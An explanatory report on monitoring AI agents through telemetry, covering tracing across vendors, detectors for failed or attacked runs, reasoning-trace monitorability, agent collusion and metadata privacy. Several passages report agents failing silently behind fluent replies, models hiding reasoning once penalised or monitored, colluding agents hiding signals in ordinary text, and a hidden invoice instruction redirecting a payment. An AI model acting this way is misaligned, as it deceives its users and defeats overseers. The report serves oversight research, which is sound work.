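Many agents reach their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common way of connecting AI systems to outside software. According to Greptime, a database company, the agent and the tool's server produce separate, unconnected traces if they don't share an identifier. OpenTelemetry added conventions for MCP in version 1.39 to fix this. The agent and the server each record a span for the tool call, and if both support W3C Trace Context, the server's span appears under the agent's.

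For MCP over the web, the identifier can go in the request's header. An MCP server can also run on the same machine as the agent and exchange messages with it through a local pipe, which has no headers, so in that case the identifier has to go inside the message.

A2A, the protocol agents use to delegate tasks to each other, also uses web requests and can carry the same header. But the overview of OpenTelemetry's conventions from before the June 2026 move lists a document for MCP and none for A2A. The vendors would have to record a delegation from vendor A to vendor B as either an ordinary `invoke_agent` span or a plain web request, and they might choose differently.

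The conventions also have no effect until somebody implements them. Wang cautions that not every MCP implementation produces these spans. With A2A, the receiving company decides whether to continue the sender's trace, and the task will succeed either way.

### When vendor B drops the identifier

Vendor B might lose the identifier because its software ignores the extra header line, or because a server in between strips it out. It might also drop it deliberately, to keep outsiders' identifiers out of its own monitoring system. The payment still goes through, but the employer gets two traces:

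```
Trace T-7731
A1  invoke_agent office-assistant             vendor A
├── A2 to A4 as before
├── A5  invoke_agent finance-agent            10:42:03 to 10:42:09, success
└── A6  chat

Trace T-8054
B1  invoke_agent finance-agent                10:42:04 to 10:42:08, no parent
├── B2 to B4 as before
└── B5  execute_tool create_transfer          success
    └── K1  POST /transfers                   bank
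```

Both traces look complete. Vendor A's ends with a successful delegation, and vendor B's looks like a task that began at vendor B. An overseer can't use them to connect the employee's request to the bank transfer, whichever one they start from.

The employer can try to match the two by time. B1 started and finished within the six seconds that A5 lasted, as we would expect if A5 caused it. The strength of this evidence depends on how busy the finance agent was. If it handled 10 of the employer's payments an hour, at random times, there is about a 98% chance that no other payment started in the same six seconds. At 600 an hour, as in a month-end payment run, the chance falls to about 37%, and the employer will often have several possible matches. Matching by time also works less well if the companies' clocks disagree by a few seconds, or if vendor B queues the task and starts it an hour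 later.

Matching records by account narrows the choice, but how far depends on the kind of account. The finance agent logged in to the bank with the employer's service account for agents. This login is metadata, and it shows which employer the payment belongs to. It can't identify the employee or the request, because every agent payment by that employer uses the same login.

The supplier's bank account number is far more specific, but it is content, and in this case it is wrong. If the assistant misread the invoice, an employer who searched the bank's records for the account number on the invoice would find nothing. Searching for 4,800 euros on 3 March would work better. To connect A5 with B1, the employer could compare the account numbers in the message vendor A sent and the message vendor B received. The numbers should match even if they are wrong, because both records hold copies of the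 same message.

Matching can show which runs probably belong together, and often the order of the steps. It can't show with certainty which of several similar requests caused a payment, especially if the assistant sent a request again after the first attempt timed out. An investigator should mark such a link as inferred so that nobody later mistakes it for a recorded one.

Other identifiers can replace the guesswork. MCP spans can record a session ID and a request number, which together identify a call if both sides kept them. A2A also gives each delegated task an identifier. If vendor B wants its own trace identifiers, it can use OpenTelemetry to link a span to one in another trace. Vendor B could start trace T-8054 and add a link to A5, which would keep its monitoring separate but still let the employer see where the task came from.

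### What the vendors' products export

Products differ in whether they export traces. OpenTelemetry's *Inside the LLM Call* compares three coding agents. Microsoft's VS Code Copilot exports traces, metrics (running totals and measurements, such as the number of tokens used) and events (single dated log entries). OpenAI's Codex exports events and metrics for model requests, tool calls and sessions. Anthropic's Claude Code exports metrics and events, and its traces are still in beta.

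Only a trace has the parent links that show which step caused which. Log events can record a tool call and share a session identifier, but an overseer may have to infer their order and causes from timestamps. Metrics don't help with a single run. They might show that payments doubled in March, but they don't identify the individual payments.

| Product | What an employer can get | Default for text | Main difficulty in joining it |
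|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code (Anthropic) | Metrics and log events; traces in beta | Length of the prompt but not its text; a placeholder for tools that users connected | Without the beta, no tree of steps |
| Claude Cowork (Anthropic) | OpenTelemetry data, once an administrator enters a destination | Email addresses, folder paths and error messages, whatever the content setting | Personal data arrives with the metadata |
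| Codex (OpenAI) | Log events and metrics | – | No traces in OpenTelemetry's comparison |
| VS Code Copilot (Microsoft) | Traces, metrics and events | No prompts or tool arguments | Someone has to switch it on |
| Microsoft 365 Copilot | Entries in Microsoft's audit log | ID numbers for messages; names of files | A separate system with its own identifiers |

The two Anthropic products both use OpenTelemetry, but their defaults differ, and Cowork's reveal more. An employer who puts records from both into one database therefore gets the more revealing Cowork data too. Before storing anything, the employer can have the collector replace email addresses with codes and remove the paths, which also makes it easier to match one employee's runs across products.

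Microsoft's customers may have to join records from Microsoft's own products. A developer's work in VS Code can produce traces, while the same person's use of the office assistant appears in the audit log. If the traces and the log share no identifier, the employer has to match records by user and time.

Companies that build their own agents have better options. Groves puts Microsoft's Agent Framework and Amazon's Strands, two toolkits for building agents, in his top group because both produce the newer OpenTelemetry format themselves. He calls Microsoft's possibly the cleanest of its kind and Amazon's close to perfect. He based these ratings on his own inspection, and Datadog has an interest in vendors adopting the format because it sells a service that receives such data.

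What can be recorded also depends on where the agent runs. An agent built with a toolkit can run inside the employer's own software, where each step can produce a span. Amazon's Bedrock Agents run as a remote service, so the caller's software can record that it invoked the agent and how long it waited, but not the agent's steps unless the service supplies them.

An overseer looking for all runs on Google's models would have to search for at least four provider names. OpenTelemetry's conventions include three: `gcp.gemini`, `gcp.vertex_ai`, and `gcp.gen_ai` for when the specific service is unknown. Groves found that OpenLIT records a fourth, plain `gemini`. Before the June move, OpenTelemetry had additional documents for Anthropic, OpenAI, Amazon's Bedrock and Microsoft's Azure AI Inference, but not for Google.

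### Agents that report nothing

Some agents export no telemetry because the vendor doesn't offer it, nobody switched it on, or employees use them without permission. An organisation can still look for traces of their activity elsewhere.

| Where to look | What it shows | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Gateway | Model and tool calls that pass through it, including their text | Calls that go around it; agents on a vendor's servers |
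| Operating-system sensor | Supported calls from programs on the organisation's own Linux machines | Other machines; steps inside a program that cause no visible call |
| Tool provider's log | Requests to that tool and what they did | The reason for a request; activity elsewhere |
| Agent identifier | That a request came from an agent, and possibly which | Agents without one, or that click through a website like a person |
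| Compute provider | Very heavy use of computing power | Individual runs and their purpose |

A gateway is a server that an organisation places between its agents and the models or tools they call. It can record each call, and some gateways can also block calls. TrueFoundry's gateway exports traces and metrics to OpenTelemetry tools and adds its own attributes. For an agent the organisation built, a gateway is probably the simplest way to get uniform records, because the developers only have to change the address the agent sends requests to. But an employee using a private subscription bypasses the gateway. The gateway also can't record what an agent does locally between model calls, such as deleting a file.

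An operating-system sensor needs no cooperation from the agent's developer. OpenTelemetry's version uses eBPF, which runs small monitoring programs inside the core of Linux. According to OpenTelemetry, it can record calls to OpenAI, Anthropic, Google's Gemini and Amazon's Bedrock, as well as MCP calls, without any change to the application. It can also add trace identifiers to calls between services, which could link an agent that produces no telemetry to the systems around it.

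Most of these calls are encrypted. TechTarget explains that the sensor attaches to the encryption library, where it can read a request before it is encrypted. The sensor could therefore read a great deal of private text, so an organisation should decide what the sensor may export before installing it.

The sensor reached version 1.0.0 on 30 October 2026, but parts of its output can still change. It runs only on Linux and needs root access (full control of the machine) or a set of special permissions, so it won't cover a coding agent on an employee's Mac. It also can't reliably recover details that exist only inside the application, such as which internal rule allowed a payment. In its overview, OpenTelemetry describes the overhead as "minimal" without giving a figure, so an organisation would have to measure it on its own machines.

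Neither a gateway nor a sensor would have helped in the payment case, because both agents ran on their vendors' servers, where the employer can't install anything. If neither vendor exported records, the employer would depend on records from the tools at either end. It is often a tool provider itself, because the agent reads its mailbox, shared files and accounting system. The file store could show that the assistant opened the invoice, and the bank statement shows the transfer. These records don't depend on either agent's vendor, but they leave out everything that happened between the two events.

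The agent identifier that Chan and colleagues propose would make the tool providers' logs more useful. The file store could record that vendor A's assistant opened the invoice, when it might otherwise record only the employee's login. If the agent identifier also included the trace identifier, the bank could store the trace identifier next to the transfer number, and the employer could use it to find the payment in the bank's records without asking vendor B.

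Compute providers are the last resort, since they could notice only very large deployments.

### Estimating how much is missing

Coverage is the share of agent activity that leaves a usable record. It is hard to measure because the missing activity is not in the records. OpenTelemetry (2026) points out in a blog post that an empty dashboard can mean either that nothing happened or that the system stopped reporting. If each agent's software sent a small signal every minute, the organisation could tell these cases apart, at least for agents it knows about.

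For those agents, the vendor's bill is another check. Many vendors charge by the token, and Greptime notes that where a provider reports both the tokens used and the tokens billed, OpenTelemetry's conventions call for the billed number, so the spans' total should be close to the bill's. If the bill shows 10 million tokens and the spans add up to 9 million, about a tenth of the usage wasn't recorded. Duplicate spans could hide such a gap, and some software leaves out token counts that are hard to obtain. The check doesn't work for vendors that charge a flat fee per user.

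An organisation can estimate how many runs it doesn't know about by comparing two independent records, a method ecologists use to count wild animals. Suppose a gateway recorded 900 agent runs in a month, the tools logged 800, and 720 runs appear in both records. The gateway recorded 720 of the 800 runs that the tools logged, or 90%. If it recorded the same share of all runs, there were about 1,000, of which about 20 appear in neither record.

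This estimate is probably too optimistic. It assumes that a run missing from one record is no more likely than any other run to be missing from the second. But if an employee uses an agent on a private laptop, with a private account and files copied from work, the run appears in neither record. The method also requires the organisation to recognise the same run in both records, so it works best where both still contain the trace identifiers.

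## What can overseers detect and measure from these records?

Once the records are in one place, an overseer can use them to catch a bad run as it happens, to find patterns across many runs, and to measure how people use agents. Metadata can do part of each job:

| Use | What metadata can show | What takes content |
|---|---|---|
| Catching a bad run | Loops, errors, refused permissions, payments over a limit | Hidden instructions, wrong arguments, false claims that a task is done |
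| Finding patterns | More failures after an update; agents that contact each other unusually often | Biased decisions; what the agents agreed |
| Measuring use | Number and length of runs, tools used, approvals, interruptions | The purpose, difficulty and risk of the work |

In the payment case, the account number is content, but the payment software could compare it with the employer's list of approved suppliers and record only the result, such as "payee approved: no". A payment to an unapproved account would then show up in the metadata, and software could hold the payment without anyone reading the invoice. If a hidden instruction in the invoice had caused the payment, the metadata wouldn't contain that instruction, so the employer could stop this payment without learning that the sender's next invoice might be dangerous too.

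### Runs with an unusual shape

Metadata are most useful when a bad run looks different from a normal one, for example because the agent keeps repeating itself. In *Detecting Silent Failures in Multi-Agentic AI Trajectories*, Pathak, Kumar and colleagues (2025) tested this at IBM on a stock-market assistant with three agents and nine tools. They labelled a run anomalous if it contained an error, departed from the path an expert expected, or used any agent or tool more than once. They trained detectors on 16 features of each OpenTelemetry trace, including the number of steps and tokens and the time taken.

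The best detector correctly classified 98% of the stock assistant's runs and 95% of the runs of another system that researched and wrote documents. A detector trained only on normal runs reached 96% and 90%. The most important features were the counts of steps and tools. A few features came from the text of prompts, so the test didn't use metadata alone.

The 98% accuracy is less impressive because about 62% of the runs were anomalous. Flagging every run would have been right 62% of the time. The rule about repeats also made the task easier, because counting tool calls was nearly enough to identify the anomalous runs. Real agents often have good reason to use a tool twice, for example to open two invoices. The detector missed some anomalies, including short runs in which the agent took a wrong path without looping or causing an error.

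According to *TrajAD* (2026), telling a pointless loop from a long, legitimate task often requires understanding the text. Its detector therefore reads the agent's thoughts, actions and tool outputs after every step, and can stop the run before the next one. Many other detectors check a run only after it ends, which is too late to stop a payment made during the run.

### Failures without an error

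An agent can also give up on a task, report no error and write a fluent reply. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (Naagarajan and Streif, 2026) compares ways of catching such failures. In the study, an agent served simulated airline and retail customers, and a run counted as a success only if the company's database ended up in the right state.

Each monitor's score was its AUROC, the chance that the monitor ranks a randomly chosen bad run as more suspicious than a randomly chosen good one. Random guessing scores 0.5, and a perfect monitor scores 1.

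| What the monitor used | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Number of steps | 0.72 |
| Length of the transcript | 0.64 |
| How far the text differed from that of successful runs | 0.55 |
| Another language model's judgement of the run | 0.43 |
| The agent model's internal activations | 0.79 |

The number of steps, which is metadata, distinguished failed runs from successful ones better than two methods that used the text. The text helped little because both kinds of run could end with the same polite hand-off to a human. But the step count is also unreliable. It scored 0.77 on the airline tasks, where failing agents tended to keep trying for longer, and only 0.59 on the retail tasks.

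Activations are the numbers a model computes internally before producing its next output. Only whoever runs the model can record them, so an employer that rents its agents would have to ask the vendor to run this kind of monitor and report the result. Even this signal was weak for failures without any tool error, where its score fell to 0.62.

The agent in these tests used a small model, Llama 3.1 8B, and failed 596 of 660 tasks. Better agents may fail in other ways.

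Overseers may also want to know at which step a run went wrong. Naagarajan and Streif found that a rule that always names the last step was right 96% of the time on the retail tasks. The rule did well because most of the failures had no single fatal step, so the labels marked where the agent gave up. When they replayed the 596 failed runs, only 66 contained a step after which the agent could no longer have succeeded. A vendor that claims high accuracy at finding the faulty step should therefore show how much better its product does than this rule.

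### Attacks that barely change the metadata

*Content-Aware Attack Detection in LLM Agent Tool-Call Traffic* (Zavrak, 2026) makes the most direct comparison of metadata with content. Zavrak used 605 normal sessions and 3,797 in which an attacker had changed what the agent sent to a tool, what the tool returned, or both. One version of the detector received only the name of each tool, a hash of the arguments and the length of the reply, while another received the text of the arguments and replies.

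The version of the detector that used metadata scored 0.64, and the version that used text scored 0.92. A simpler kind of detector reached 0.975 with the text. The attacks mostly changed the content of the messages rather than the sequence of tools, so the metadata contained little evidence of them.

This probably overstates the gap for oversight in general. Zavrak's metadata left out the permission, the user, the time and the status of each call, any of which might expose an agent that misbehaves. All the attacked sessions came from one model, while the normal ones came from eight, and Zavrak acknowledges that the detector that read the text may have partly learned to recognise that one model's style. On a different dataset with more varied attacks, no detector that read the text scored above 0.79.

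Access to text also improved detection least when attacks made only small changes. Zavrak's detector caught 87% of the attacks that altered both arguments and replies, but only 37% of those that altered arguments alone. The misdirected payment had one wrong argument, so a general-purpose detector might well miss it even with full access to content. Checking the account number against the supplier file would be more reliable.

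His study also shows that a test can easily overstate how well a monitor works. When the same tasks appeared in both the training data and the test, the metadata score rose from 0.64 to 0.90. The detector had learned which tools go with which task, which wouldn't help with a new task. An organisation that buys a monitor should ask whether the vendor tested it on tasks that weren't in its training data.

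Some detectors use only part of the content. *TraceAegis* (2025) relies on tool calls recorded at a gateway, because prompts and reasoning are often confidential. This could suit an employer that can't see inside its vendors' agents. But the detector still uses each tool's inputs and outputs, which may include whole emails or customer files.

A monitor can flag harmless activity as an attack even when its records are detailed. Del Rosario (2026), in *Temporal Attack Pattern Detection in Multi-Agent AI Workflows*, trained a language model to detect attacks in OpenTelemetry traces and tested it on 15 malicious and 15 harmless runs. It labelled 9 of the malicious runs and 10 of the harmless ones as malicious, and all the others as "suspicious", so it cleared none of the harmless runs. It mistook a routine report for data theft because the agent had queried a database, made a PDF and emailed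 it. Thirty runs are too few for a reliable error rate, and Del Rosario blames training data that consisted mostly of attacks. But an agent stealing data might take the same three steps, and the monitor would need information about who was supposed to receive the report to tell the two apart.

### Reading the agent's reasoning

A reasoning trace can show why an agent acted when the record of its actions does not. In an example from *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), a model writes that it is transferring money because a website told it to, whereas the tool call would show only the transfer.

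Researchers call a trace monitorable if a monitor can use it to tell whether the model is taking dangerous actions. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) distinguishes this from faithfulness, which is whether the trace reflects how the model reached its answer. A trace could leave out a lot and still be monitorable, as long as it included the incriminating part in readable form. This holds only for harmful actions that the model can't carry out without reasoning, because it could take an easy one without writing anything down.

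*On the Chain-of-Thought Monitorability of Looped Language Models* (2026) compares monitors that saw only a model's actions, only its reasoning, or all its messages. Monitors that saw only actions did much worse. In some tasks, the researchers planted a cue in the prompt and checked whether a monitor could tell that the cue had influenced the answer. In several examples, the reasoning mentioned the cue, but the final answer became short and left it out.

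That supports collecting reasoning, but it gives little idea of how much an overseer of real agents would gain. The models only answered questions, and an agent that calls ten tools leaves far more evidence in its actions than a model that gives a one-line answer. At least one of the models was also very small, with 1.4 billion parameters, and all were of an unusual type that passes its internal state through the same layers several times.

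The benefit may not last either. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* raises the concern that models might write less revealing traces if they detect that they are being monitored. Baker and colleagues found that penalising bad thoughts can teach a model to hide them, which supports this concern. Models that reason in internal numbers instead of words would leave overseers less to read.

### Ten harmful runs in a million

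Even a very accurate detector produces mostly false alarms when the thing it looks for is rare. Suppose a company's agents carry out 1,000,000 runs a day, of which 10 are harmful. A detector catches 90% of the harmful runs and wrongly flags 0.1% of the harmless ones:

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful runs | 9 | 1 | 10 |
| Harmless runs | 1,000 | 998,990 | 999,990 |

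Fewer than 1 in 100 alerts points to a harmful run. At ten minutes each, reviewing the day's alerts takes 168 hours, or 21 people working eight-hour days, to find nine harmful runs. A reviewer tired by a hundred false alarms in a row may also dismiss a real one.

False alarms also reduce the privacy of the people whose runs are reviewed. At about 1,000 a day, reviewers would open 365,000 harmless runs a year, each containing somebody's emails, invoices or questions. If the false alarms were spread evenly, an employee whose agent made 20 runs a day on 250 working days would have about five harmless runs read every year. But someone who tests security software or emails a lot of reports would probably have more of their work read than a colleague with a more ordinary job.

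For half the alerts to be real, the detector could wrongly flag only about 1 harmless run in 111,000. Published detectors wrongly flag far more. Zavrak's best detector caught 93% of attacks but also flagged 7% of normal sessions, which would mean about 71,000 false alerts a day here. Naagarajan and Streif calculate that, at a 10% false-alarm rate, a quarter of their detector's alerts would be real if 5% of runs failed, and 6% would be real if 1% failed. They recommend using the detector to rank runs for human review.

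An additional check can help if it makes different mistakes. If it kept 90% of the real alerts and 1% of the false ones, reviewers would get about 8 real alerts and 10 false ones a day. The check might need the content of all 1,009 flagged runs, but software could read those, and people would open only 18. Rao and colleagues list the balance between automated and human-validated monitoring among their open questions.

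Exact rules suffer less from this problem than general detectors do. A rule such as "Hold any payment to an account that isn't on the list" might produce a few false alarms when the company takes on new suppliers, but a reviewer could resolve them by checking only the payee.

Naagarajan and Streif also warn that a company could use a lightweight detector to find failed runs and quietly drop them. They want the audit trail to include the detector's alerts, so that an overseer would notice if someone removed them.

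### Patterns across many runs

A detector that is too noisy to judge one run can still show that something has changed. If it normally raises about 1,000 false alerts a day, chance alone would move that number by a few dozen. A jump to 1,500 alerts the day after a model update would be worth investigating, and the overseer could notice it without opening any runs. The jump might have a harmless cause, such as month-end payment processing.

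Metadata can narrow down the cause of a problem. An overseer could compare model versions and find, for example, that the new one skips the supplier lookup before 6% of payments, up from 1% with the old one. This comparison requires only the model version, the tool names and the order of the steps.

Comparing vendors is harder because they may use the same field differently. Vendor A might record "success" when its agent has finished the task, while vendor B might record it when its agent has only sent a reply. Vendor B's agent would then look more reliable than it is.

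Overseers need content to detect some patterns. To find out whether a hiring agent is biased, for example, they need its decisions and some information about the applicants, including characteristics such as sex or ethnicity that the employer may have avoided recording.

### Agents that collude

Agents can also work together against the interests of the people they serve. To help detect this, Idowu, Almasoud and Alfahid (2026), in *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems*, recommend that platforms log messages between agents, with their times and routing; actions such as bids, prices and tool calls; and what agents read from and write to memory.

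Overseers need more than agents' messages to detect collusion. Idowu and colleagues cite simulations by Calvano and colleagues in which separate pricing programs learned to keep prices above the competitive level without communicating. Agents that do communicate can hide signals in ordinary-looking text. Regulators of electricity markets already screen bids and prices for suspicious patterns, and an overseer of agents could do the same.

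Nakamura, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Colosseum*, tested actions and conversations together. Their agents shared out tasks, such as software jobs or hospital transfers, to achieve the best joint score. To judge the actions, Nakamura and colleagues compared the joint score in normal operation with the score after a group of agents had made its choices:

*loss = normal joint score − joint score with the group's choices*

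Under this measure, a group counts as colluding if the loss it causes reaches a chosen threshold. If the agents normally score 100 and the group's choices bring this down to 85, the loss is 15. Clumsy agents could also cause a loss, so an auditor would want to know whether the group gained anything. A language model checked the conversations for signs of collusion.

The two methods often disagreed. Some agents wrote messages planning to collude but then chose harmless actions, which Nakamura and colleagues call "collusion on paper". An overseer who read only the messages would wrongly accuse these agents and miss any that colluded without saying so.

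Another test, across 19 models, gave two agents a private channel without telling them to collude, and most of the models showed some tendency to collude. But in the example message from such a channel, one agent claims a task that suits its skills and suggests that the other take a different one to avoid duplicating work, which would count as good teamwork in many workplaces.

Idowu and colleagues note that nobody has a general test for where useful cooperation ends and collusion begins. Agents may also act alike without colluding, because their models learned from the same data. An overseer therefore needs to know what behaviour is normal in a given market or task, but new uses of agents may have no such baseline.

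*Detecting Multi-Agent Collusion Through Multi-Agent Interpretability* (2026) proposes that developers with access to a model's internals look for signs of collusion in its activations, as a complement to reading transcripts, and introduces a set of tests called NARCBench. *What Do Collusion Probes Read?* (2026) identifies a flaw in the tests behind the high scores reported for such methods. The researchers who ran those tests had instructed every colluding agent to collude and none of the honest ones, so a detector could score well by recognising the instruction. A fairer test would include agents that received the same instruction and refused.

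When agents come from several vendors, an overseer may not have all their records in one place. Trace identifiers connect agents that work on the same task, but the pricing agents of two competing shops share no task. Each shop holds its own agent's records and has good reasons not to show them to the other, even though any pattern across the two agents appears only when their records are combined.

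### Measuring how people use agents

The largest of these measurements comes from a model developer, Anthropic. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) uses a privacy-preserving tool to analyse data from two sources. The first is a random sample of 998,481 tool calls that customers' agents made through Anthropic's public programming interface (API). The second is Anthropic's own coding agent, Claude Code, whose sessions the company can follow from start to finish.

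A turn lasts from when Claude starts working until it finishes, it asks a question, or the user interrupts. The last column below shows what an overseer would need in order to repeat each measurement.

| Measure | Result | Data needed |
|---|---|---|
| Typical (median) turn in Claude Code | About 45 seconds | Metadata |
| Turn length that only 1 in 1,000 turns exceeds | From under 25 minutes to over 45, between October 2025 and January 2026 | Metadata |
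| Sessions in which Claude Code needs no approvals | About 20% for newer users, over 40% by a user's 750th session | Metadata |
| Turns that users interrupt | 5% for new users, about 9% for experienced ones | Metadata |
| API tool calls with at least one apparent safeguard | 80% | Content |
| API tool calls with a human apparently involved | 73% | Content |
| API tool calls that appear irreversible | 0.8% | Content |
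| API tool calls for software engineering | Nearly 50% | Content |

The interruptions suggest that experienced users stop checking every step and instead watch for trouble. An overseer who tracked only approvals might conclude that these users had stopped paying attention. Anthropic favours the first explanation, and argues from it that regulators shouldn't require a human to approve every action. It concedes that experienced users may also interrupt more because they take on harder tasks. An independent study would be useful, since Anthropic sells the product that an approval requirement would slow down.

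Figures that depend on reading the content of calls are less certain. Anthropic had Claude classify each call from its context, including the system prompt and the conversation so far, and privacy limits kept staff from checking the underlying data by hand. In the company's validation, Claude sometimes classified calls as having human involvement when they had none, so the true share of calls with human involvement is probably below the estimated 73%. Human involvement appeared to fall from 87% of calls on the simplest tasks to 67% on the most complex.

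Claude also rated the risk of each call from 1 to 10. Most calls got low ratings, and the riskiest groups included calls that planted backdoors to steal passwords for other software. Anthropic thinks many of these were security tests, but it couldn't be sure. It also couldn't tell whether an agent's cryptocurrency trades really took place, which a bank or an exchange could check in its own records.

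Rare uses are missing from the results because Anthropic leaves out groups with too few calls or customers. That protects customers, but one customer doing something dangerous wouldn't appear either. The sample also over-represents busy agents, since an agent that edits 200 files has 200 chances of being selected, while one that sends a single email has one.

These figures describe one company's customers in late 2025 and early 2026. A later analysis by Anthropic covers about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from about 235,000 people up to April 2026, but it is also limited to one product.

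Anthropic's biggest limitation is that it has no reliable way to link the requests from a customer's agent into one session, so it studied them one at a time. It could see that an agent had sent an email, but could not follow the rest of the run. If vendor A's assistant and vendor B's finance agent both ran on Claude, Anthropic might process every model call in the misdirected payment without knowing that the calls belonged to the same task. Customers could pass on a shared trace identifier, but that would also let Anthropic piece together more of what their users were doing. The company calls for research across the industry on linking requests while preserving privacy.

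## Does leaving out the content protect people's privacy?

An employer that follows OpenTelemetry's conventions, which leave out message text by default, may not fully protect people's privacy. Governments defended collecting phone records on the grounds that they contain the numbers, times and lengths of calls but none of the words. *Machine Learning Against Terrorism*, a paper on mass surveillance, calls this argument the "appeal to metadata" and considers it at least partly flawed, because software can find patterns that reveal sensitive content and because people use the word "metadata" rather loosely.

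### What phone records revealed

The US National Security Agency once collected phone metadata nationwide. Mayer, Mutchler and Mitchell studied how much such records reveal in *Evaluating the privacy properties of telephone metadata* (2016), using metadata from more than 800 volunteers, covering over 250,000 calls and 1.2 million texts. One volunteer had called a cardiologist, a local drugstore and a hotline for a heart monitor, and so probably had an irregular heartbeat. Another had often called a gun dealer that advertises semi-automatic rifles and the support line of a company that makes them. The researchers needed only about six months of records to learn such details, according to *Stanford computer scientists show telephone metadata can reveal surprisingly sensitive personal information* (Stanford News, 2016).

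An earlier report from the project, Mayer and Mutchler's *MetaPhone* (2014), covered 546 volunteers, of whom 57% had called a health service, 10% a legal service and 8% a religious organisation. The researchers guessed that people belonged to the religion they called most, and were right about 11 of the 15 whose religion they could check on Facebook. They confirmed the heart condition and the rifle from public sources, but thought it too intrusive to ask other volunteers about similar guesses. The project therefore shows that strangers can draw intimate conclusions from metadata, but provides little evidence of how often those conclusions would be right.

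The share of numbers identified also depends on how much effort goes into the search. In the 2014 report, automatic searches of two public directories identified only 18% of the numbers. The 2016 study added manual searches and a commercial database, and Chicago Policy Review's *Metadata* gives the study's success rate as 82%.

As with a phone call, how much an agent's tool call reveals without its content depends on what is called. A call to `send_email` reveals about as little as a call to a company's switchboard, while a call to a clinic's booking tool reveals as much as a call to the clinic. Phone numbers have to be looked up, but tool names are usually readable. Claude Code therefore helps protect privacy by replacing the names of user-connected tools with a placeholder.

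### Recognising a topic from encrypted traffic

Chatbots usually send an answer a few words at a time. Encryption hides the words but not the size of each packet of data, and longer words make larger packets. In *Whisper Leak*, McDonald and Bar Or (2025) tested whether someone watching the network, such as an internet provider, could recognise a topic from the packets' sizes and timing.

Researchers wrote 100 versions of a question about whether money laundering is legal, and sent each version 100 times to each of 28 language models. They mixed these with up to 11,716 unrelated questions, trained classifiers on the encrypted traffic, and tested them on versions of the question the classifiers hadn't seen. The score combined the share of target conversations a classifier found with the share of its alerts that were right, with 100% being perfect. The best classifier scored above 98% for 12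 of the 28 models, according to the results table (the paper's text gives the number as 17). The lowest score was 71%, for one of Amazon's models.

In real traffic, a sensitive topic would be much rarer than in the test. McDonald and Bar Or project that if only 1 conversation in 10,000 were about money laundering, an attacker could still find 5% to 20% of these conversations on 17 of the models with no false alarms. Their test was too small to establish this, because even if none of the 11,716 unrelated questions caused a false alarm, the true rate could be as high as 1 in 3,900. At that rate, an attacker who found a fifth of the money laundering conversations would get about 13 false alarms for every correct alarm. For OpenAI's o1-mini, the projected share of alarms that are correct falls from 100% to 10.5% if the attacker tries to find half of these conversations.

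Whisper Leak doesn't apply directly to stored telemetry, because spans don't normally include the size of every packet. McDonald and Bar Or also describe a related attack that applies better, in which Zhang and colleagues found that the total length of an answer can reveal the language a model is translating into or the category it has assigned to a text. Zhang and colleagues had to estimate the token count from the response time, but OpenTelemetry recommends recording the exact count. If an agent sorted patients' messages and wrote longer answers for urgent cases, someone could use the token counts to guess which patients were urgent.

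After McDonald and Bar Or reported the problem, OpenAI, Microsoft, Mistral and xAI introduced fixes. OpenAI and Microsoft add random text to each packet, which lowered the attack's score against one model from 97.5% to 92.9%. The added text makes eavesdropping harder but doesn't change the token counts in the telemetry.

### Guessing a prompt from the sites an agent visits

A research agent may visit 70 to 140 websites to answer one question. Jeong, Teymoorianfard and colleagues (2025), in *Network-Level Prompt and Trait Leakage in Local Research Agents*, tested how much an observer could learn from the names of these sites alone. They gave a language model five examples of prompts with the sites that each had led to, then asked it to guess 20 new prompts from their lists of sites. Another model compared each guess with the real prompt on a scale from 0 to 1:

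| What the observer knew | Same purpose | Same kind of source | Same subject | Overall similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Names of the sites | 0.77 | 0.74 | 0.52 | 0.42 |
| Full web addresses | 0.81 | 0.81 | 0.62 | 0.60 |

For the first result, Jeong and colleagues report that the observer recovered over 73% of the prompts' "functional and domain knowledge", but that figure comes from average similarity scores and doesn't mean the observer recovered 73% of the prompts. The scoring was also deliberately generous. If the user had wanted to compare digital nomad visas in Italy and Spain, a guess about work visas across southern Europe would count as a success. A rough guess about visas would do little harm to the user's privacy, but a guess of "signs of depression" would reveal something private even without the exact wording.

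Telemetry can make this attack easier. An internet provider can't normally read full web addresses and has to separate the agent's visits from advertising and other traffic, while an agent's spans may contain the full addresses, already sorted by task and user. Missing records would not protect privacy much, since the score for purpose was still 0.77 when the observer saw only 60% of the sites. Knowing the times of the visits made no consistent difference.

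Jeong and colleagues also tried to profile people over time. They gave an agent prompts from invented people, each with 32 traits such as age, income and religion. After three sessions, the observer could usually guess 6 to 10 traits well. After seven, it could usually guess 12 to 14, and 19 in the best case.

Real people may be harder to profile, because a language model wrote the prompts and deliberately worked some of the traits into them. Some of the best results may also reflect guessing the most common answer. The observer scored 0.98 on health insurance and 0.90 on veteran status, but if the invented people resembled the US population, guessing "insured" and "not a veteran" every time would usually be right.

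### Finding one employee among 5,000

Organisations often replace names in telemetry with codes. One way to check whether this hides people is to count the bits of identifying information that remain. Each bit halves the number of people who match the data, so singling out one of 5,000 employees takes log₂ 5,000, or about 12.3 bits.

Suppose the metadata contain the hour at which each employee starts work (24 values), a project (64) and an office (4). If the values are independent and evenly spread, they carry

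*log₂ 24 + log₂ 64 + log₂ 4 = 4.6 + 6 + 2 = 12.6 bits*

There are 6,144 possible combinations, slightly more than the 5,000 needed to give each employee a different one, but this wouldn't expose everyone. If the combinations were distributed at random, some would belong to two or three employees and others to none. About 44% of employees would be the only one with their combination.

Real data carry less information on average because people cluster. If half the employees start at 9, a quarter at 8, an eighth at 10 and the rest are spread evenly over the other hours, the starting hour carries 2.3 bits on average, compared with 4.6 if all 24 hours were equally common. The fields also overlap, since a project team often sits in one office.

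But an average hides large differences between people:

| | Typical employee | Unusual employee |
|---|---|---|
| Starting hour | 9 a.m., like 2,500 people (1.0 bit) | 3 a.m., like 30 people (7.4 bits) |
| Project | 500 people (3.3 bits) | 50 people (6.6 bits) |
| Office | 2,500 people (1.0 bit) | 250 people (4.3 bits) |
| Total, if independent | 5.3 bits | 18.3 bits |
| Who fits | About 125 people | Almost certainly one |

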